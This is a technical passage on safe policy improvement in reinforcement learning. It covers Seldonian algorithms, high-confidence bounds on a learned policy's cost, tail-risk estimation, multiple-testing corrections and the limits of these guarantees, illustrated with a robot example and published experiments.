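A confidence bound for a single policy is not valid if a learner chose that policy because it did well on the same data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore divides the trajectories before training. It uses one fifth of them to search for one candidate policy and the other four fifths to test that candidate once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

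For each policy, the search uses the training data to predict the confidence bound on the test data. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the test. If none is predicted to pass, it proposes the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.

With few trajectories, the search often finds policies that do very well on the training data but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and choose the new policy's share by cross-validation. If a robot's old policy has p = 0.5 and the new policy's share is capped at 40 percent, the mixture can't exceed p = 0.7. Staying close to the old policy also keeps the weights small, which gives the candidate a better chance of passing.

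An algorithm must be able to return no policy, because some data sets can't support any acceptable one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recommends falling back on the existing policy in that case. It also points out that an algorithm that never returns a solution would satisfy the safety requirement, so designers must also judge an algorithm by how often it finds a useful policy. The fallback is safe only if the existing policy is feasible. The robot's existing policy is feasible, but the policy that generated Le and colleagues' frozen-lake data fell into a hole more often than their limit allowed. In such a case, falling back after an inconclusive test means keeping a policy known to be infeasible.

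### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extend this approach to other kinds of machine learning and to any measure of harm that a user can estimate from data. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. For a cost limit d, g(π) = J_C(π) − d. The user chooses g and δ, and the designer of the algorithm must ensure that the inequality holds. An algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed, is "quasi-Seldonian".

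The probability in the guarantee comes from the random sampling of the data. A particular policy is either feasible or not, and the guarantee limits how often the algorithm would return an infeasible one if someone repeated the procedure with new data.

Their reinforcement learning algorithm compares the new policy's harm with the old policy's, not with a fixed limit. This suits an owner who wants to be no worse off than before. But under this rule, the robot's owner could never accept a policy faster than p = 0.5, even though the limit allows almost three times the old policy's cost.

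*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts these high-probability guarantees with bounds on an expected value, which are tighter on average but allow occasional violations. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the solutions it produces and can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. The robot's owner could still apply the safety test alone to such a policy, provided the policy's developer had not used the test records.

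### Results of the tests

For an online advertising problem, Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to data from the website of a large company. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 decisions and the proposed one 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the truncated lower bound on the new policy's clicks per user was 0.077 at 95 percent confidence, barely more than the old policy earned. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. Clicks are rare, like the robot's collisions, and it took millions of trajectories to confirm an improvement of 12 percent. The company could collect that many in days or weeks because its site had several hundred thousand visitors per day, but few robot owners could do the same.

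The policy-improvement algorithm needed less data on easier problems. On the mountain-car task, it found a better policy from 900 trajectories with the exact bound and from 400 with cross-validation. A version that alternated between collecting data and improving the policy needed as few as 50 trajectories with the bootstrap. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on this task, and never on a small grid or in a second advertising problem. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials. An error rate far below the permitted 5 percent suggests that the tests rejected many good policies.

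The 2019 paper includes a test in which the reward and the harm are separate. The policy calculates how much insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and the harm is low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it was able to improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5 percent.

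A more accurate estimator allows more good policies to be accepted. In their experiment with safety margins, Jiang and Li generated 40 candidate policies for the mountain-car task by dividing the data in four ways and mixing each resulting policy with the old one in ten proportions. The agent considered only the candidate with the highest lower bound. It improved much more with the doubly robust estimator than with importance sampling, which could rarely justify accepting a policy very different from the old one. When the candidates were deliberately bad, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling at 5,000 trajectories.

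*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) applies the t-test directly to cost. After a few training updates, the algorithm uses held-out trajectories to calculate an upper bound on each of the new policy's costs. It releases the policy only if every bound is at or below its threshold, which can be the current policy's estimated cost. Berducci and Grosu compared the algorithm with an ordinary policy-gradient method in several runs of a simulated task, in which a cart balances a pole for 200 steps. Both methods improved return and reduced cost at a learning rate of 0.025, and the ordinary method was faster. At a rate of 0.25, the ordinary method's cost fluctuated sharply, while the tested policies improved steadily.

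The experiment shows that rejecting doubtful updates stabilises training. It doesn't establish that the error rate is 5 percent, because the upper bound uses trajectory-wise importance sampling, which has the weakness described for the robot. This weakness is less severe when updates are small.

### Upper bounds during training

A learner can also use an upper bound in place of the cost estimate while choosing a policy. COptiDICE, the constrained method based on visit ratios, does this by considering all distributions of transitions within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the records and requiring the highest cost under any of them to stay within the limit. For small ε, this adds about √(2ε) standard deviations of the weighted cost to the estimate. A 95 percent bound from the t-test adds 1.65/√n standard deviations, so with 1,000 independent records, ε ≈ 0.0014 gives about the same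 margin. COPO, which Polosky and colleagues proposed in 2022, projects policies onto the cost constraint and gives confidence bounds on cost that hold for a finite number of records.

These margins come from a statistical argument, unlike the upper estimates from several critics. But the argument depends on accurate visit ratios, and COptiDICE learns its ratios from the same data as its policy. In the comparison with O3SRL, COptiDICE's average cost was above the limit on seven of eight tasks. The policy's owner would still need a separate test before deployment.

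### When the limit concerns the tail

If the limit applies to bad runs instead of the average, the owner has to estimate the distribution of a run's total cost. Importance sampling can do this too. The probability that the candidate's cost in a run is at most x is

F(x) = E_μ[w × 1(C ≤ x)]

where 1(C ≤ x) is 1 if the recorded run cost at most x and 0 otherwise. Averaging the weighted indicators for every x gives an estimate of the whole distribution. From this, the owner can calculate the probability of exceeding a given cost or the average cost of the worst tenth of runs.

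To test a limit on bad runs, the owner needs an upper bound on 1 − F(x), which means a lower bound on F(x). Truncating large weights is safe here without any further change because the indicator is never negative. The largest value before weighting is also 1 instead of 9, which reduces the noise.

The tail is still harder to estimate than the mean because fewer records contain information about it. Suppose the limit concerns runs with two or more collisions. These make up about 0.9 percent of runs for the candidate with p = 0.9. A data set of 1,000 records from p = 0.5 contains about one such run on average, and about a third of such data sets contain none. Subtracting the estimate of F(1) from 1 would then give a figure that depends almost entirely on chance variation in the weights.

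*SMC-ES* (2026) guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that an individual run of the policy has probability at most ε of violating a safety constraint or earning less than a stated reward. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 independent runs without such a failure would be enough for a policy fixed in advance, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But the guarantee is about runs of the policy itself, so someone with only another policy's records would have to reweight them, and 299 records would then support a much weaker guarantee.

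### Testing more than once

Testing another candidate each time one fails raises the chance of accepting an infeasible policy. If 20 infeasible policies each have a 5 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Tests on the same records are not independent. The chance that at least one infeasible policy passes is still at most 20δ, but this bound is uninformative for δ = 0.05 because it equals 100 percent.

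The owner can restore the guarantee by using δ/20 for each test. The margin then grows from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors, and the chance of accepting p = 0.7 in the first example falls from 92 to about 65 percent. This correction works only if the owner fixes the list of candidates before looking at the test data, because test data that influence the choice of a later candidate become training data.

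Berducci and Grosu's algorithm divides δ by the number of costs, so that the guarantee covers all of them together. But within each round it may test several versions of the policy on the same held-out data until one passes, without correcting for the number of versions. Jiang and Li's experiment raises the same concern, because the agent chooses the highest of 40 bounds.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that over k rounds of its repeated algorithm, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is therefore 50 percent instead of the 10 percent originally stated.

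The version with this guarantee discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant that keeps the data, so each test has more trajectories than the last. Old test results then influence which policy the algorithm proposes next, which introduces error. Thomas and colleagues expected this error to be much smaller than the amount by which the exact bound is too conservative. This is plausible for the exact bound, but an approximate upper bound on cost may not be conservative enough to offset the error.

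### What a valid bound leaves uncovered

These guarantees all assume that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when it changes, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. The robot's policy with p = 0.8 is feasible when driving fast while hurried causes a collision 2 percent of the time. If winter ice raised that probability to 2.3 percent, the policy would exceed the limit, however many summer records the owner had used to tighten the confidence bound.

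The bounds also assume that the weights are correct. If the owner has the wrong action probabilities for the old policy, or if human drivers slowed down for hazards that nobody recorded, more data will narrow the bound around the wrong cost. A confidence level accounts for only sampling error, so the owner also needs a sensitivity analysis.

Finally, the test controls only the harm that the cost function measures. The 2019 paper states that its framework doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The robot's cost function counts collisions, so if pedestrians avoided most collisions by jumping out of the way, a policy could pass the test by a large margin while making the crossings frightening to use.
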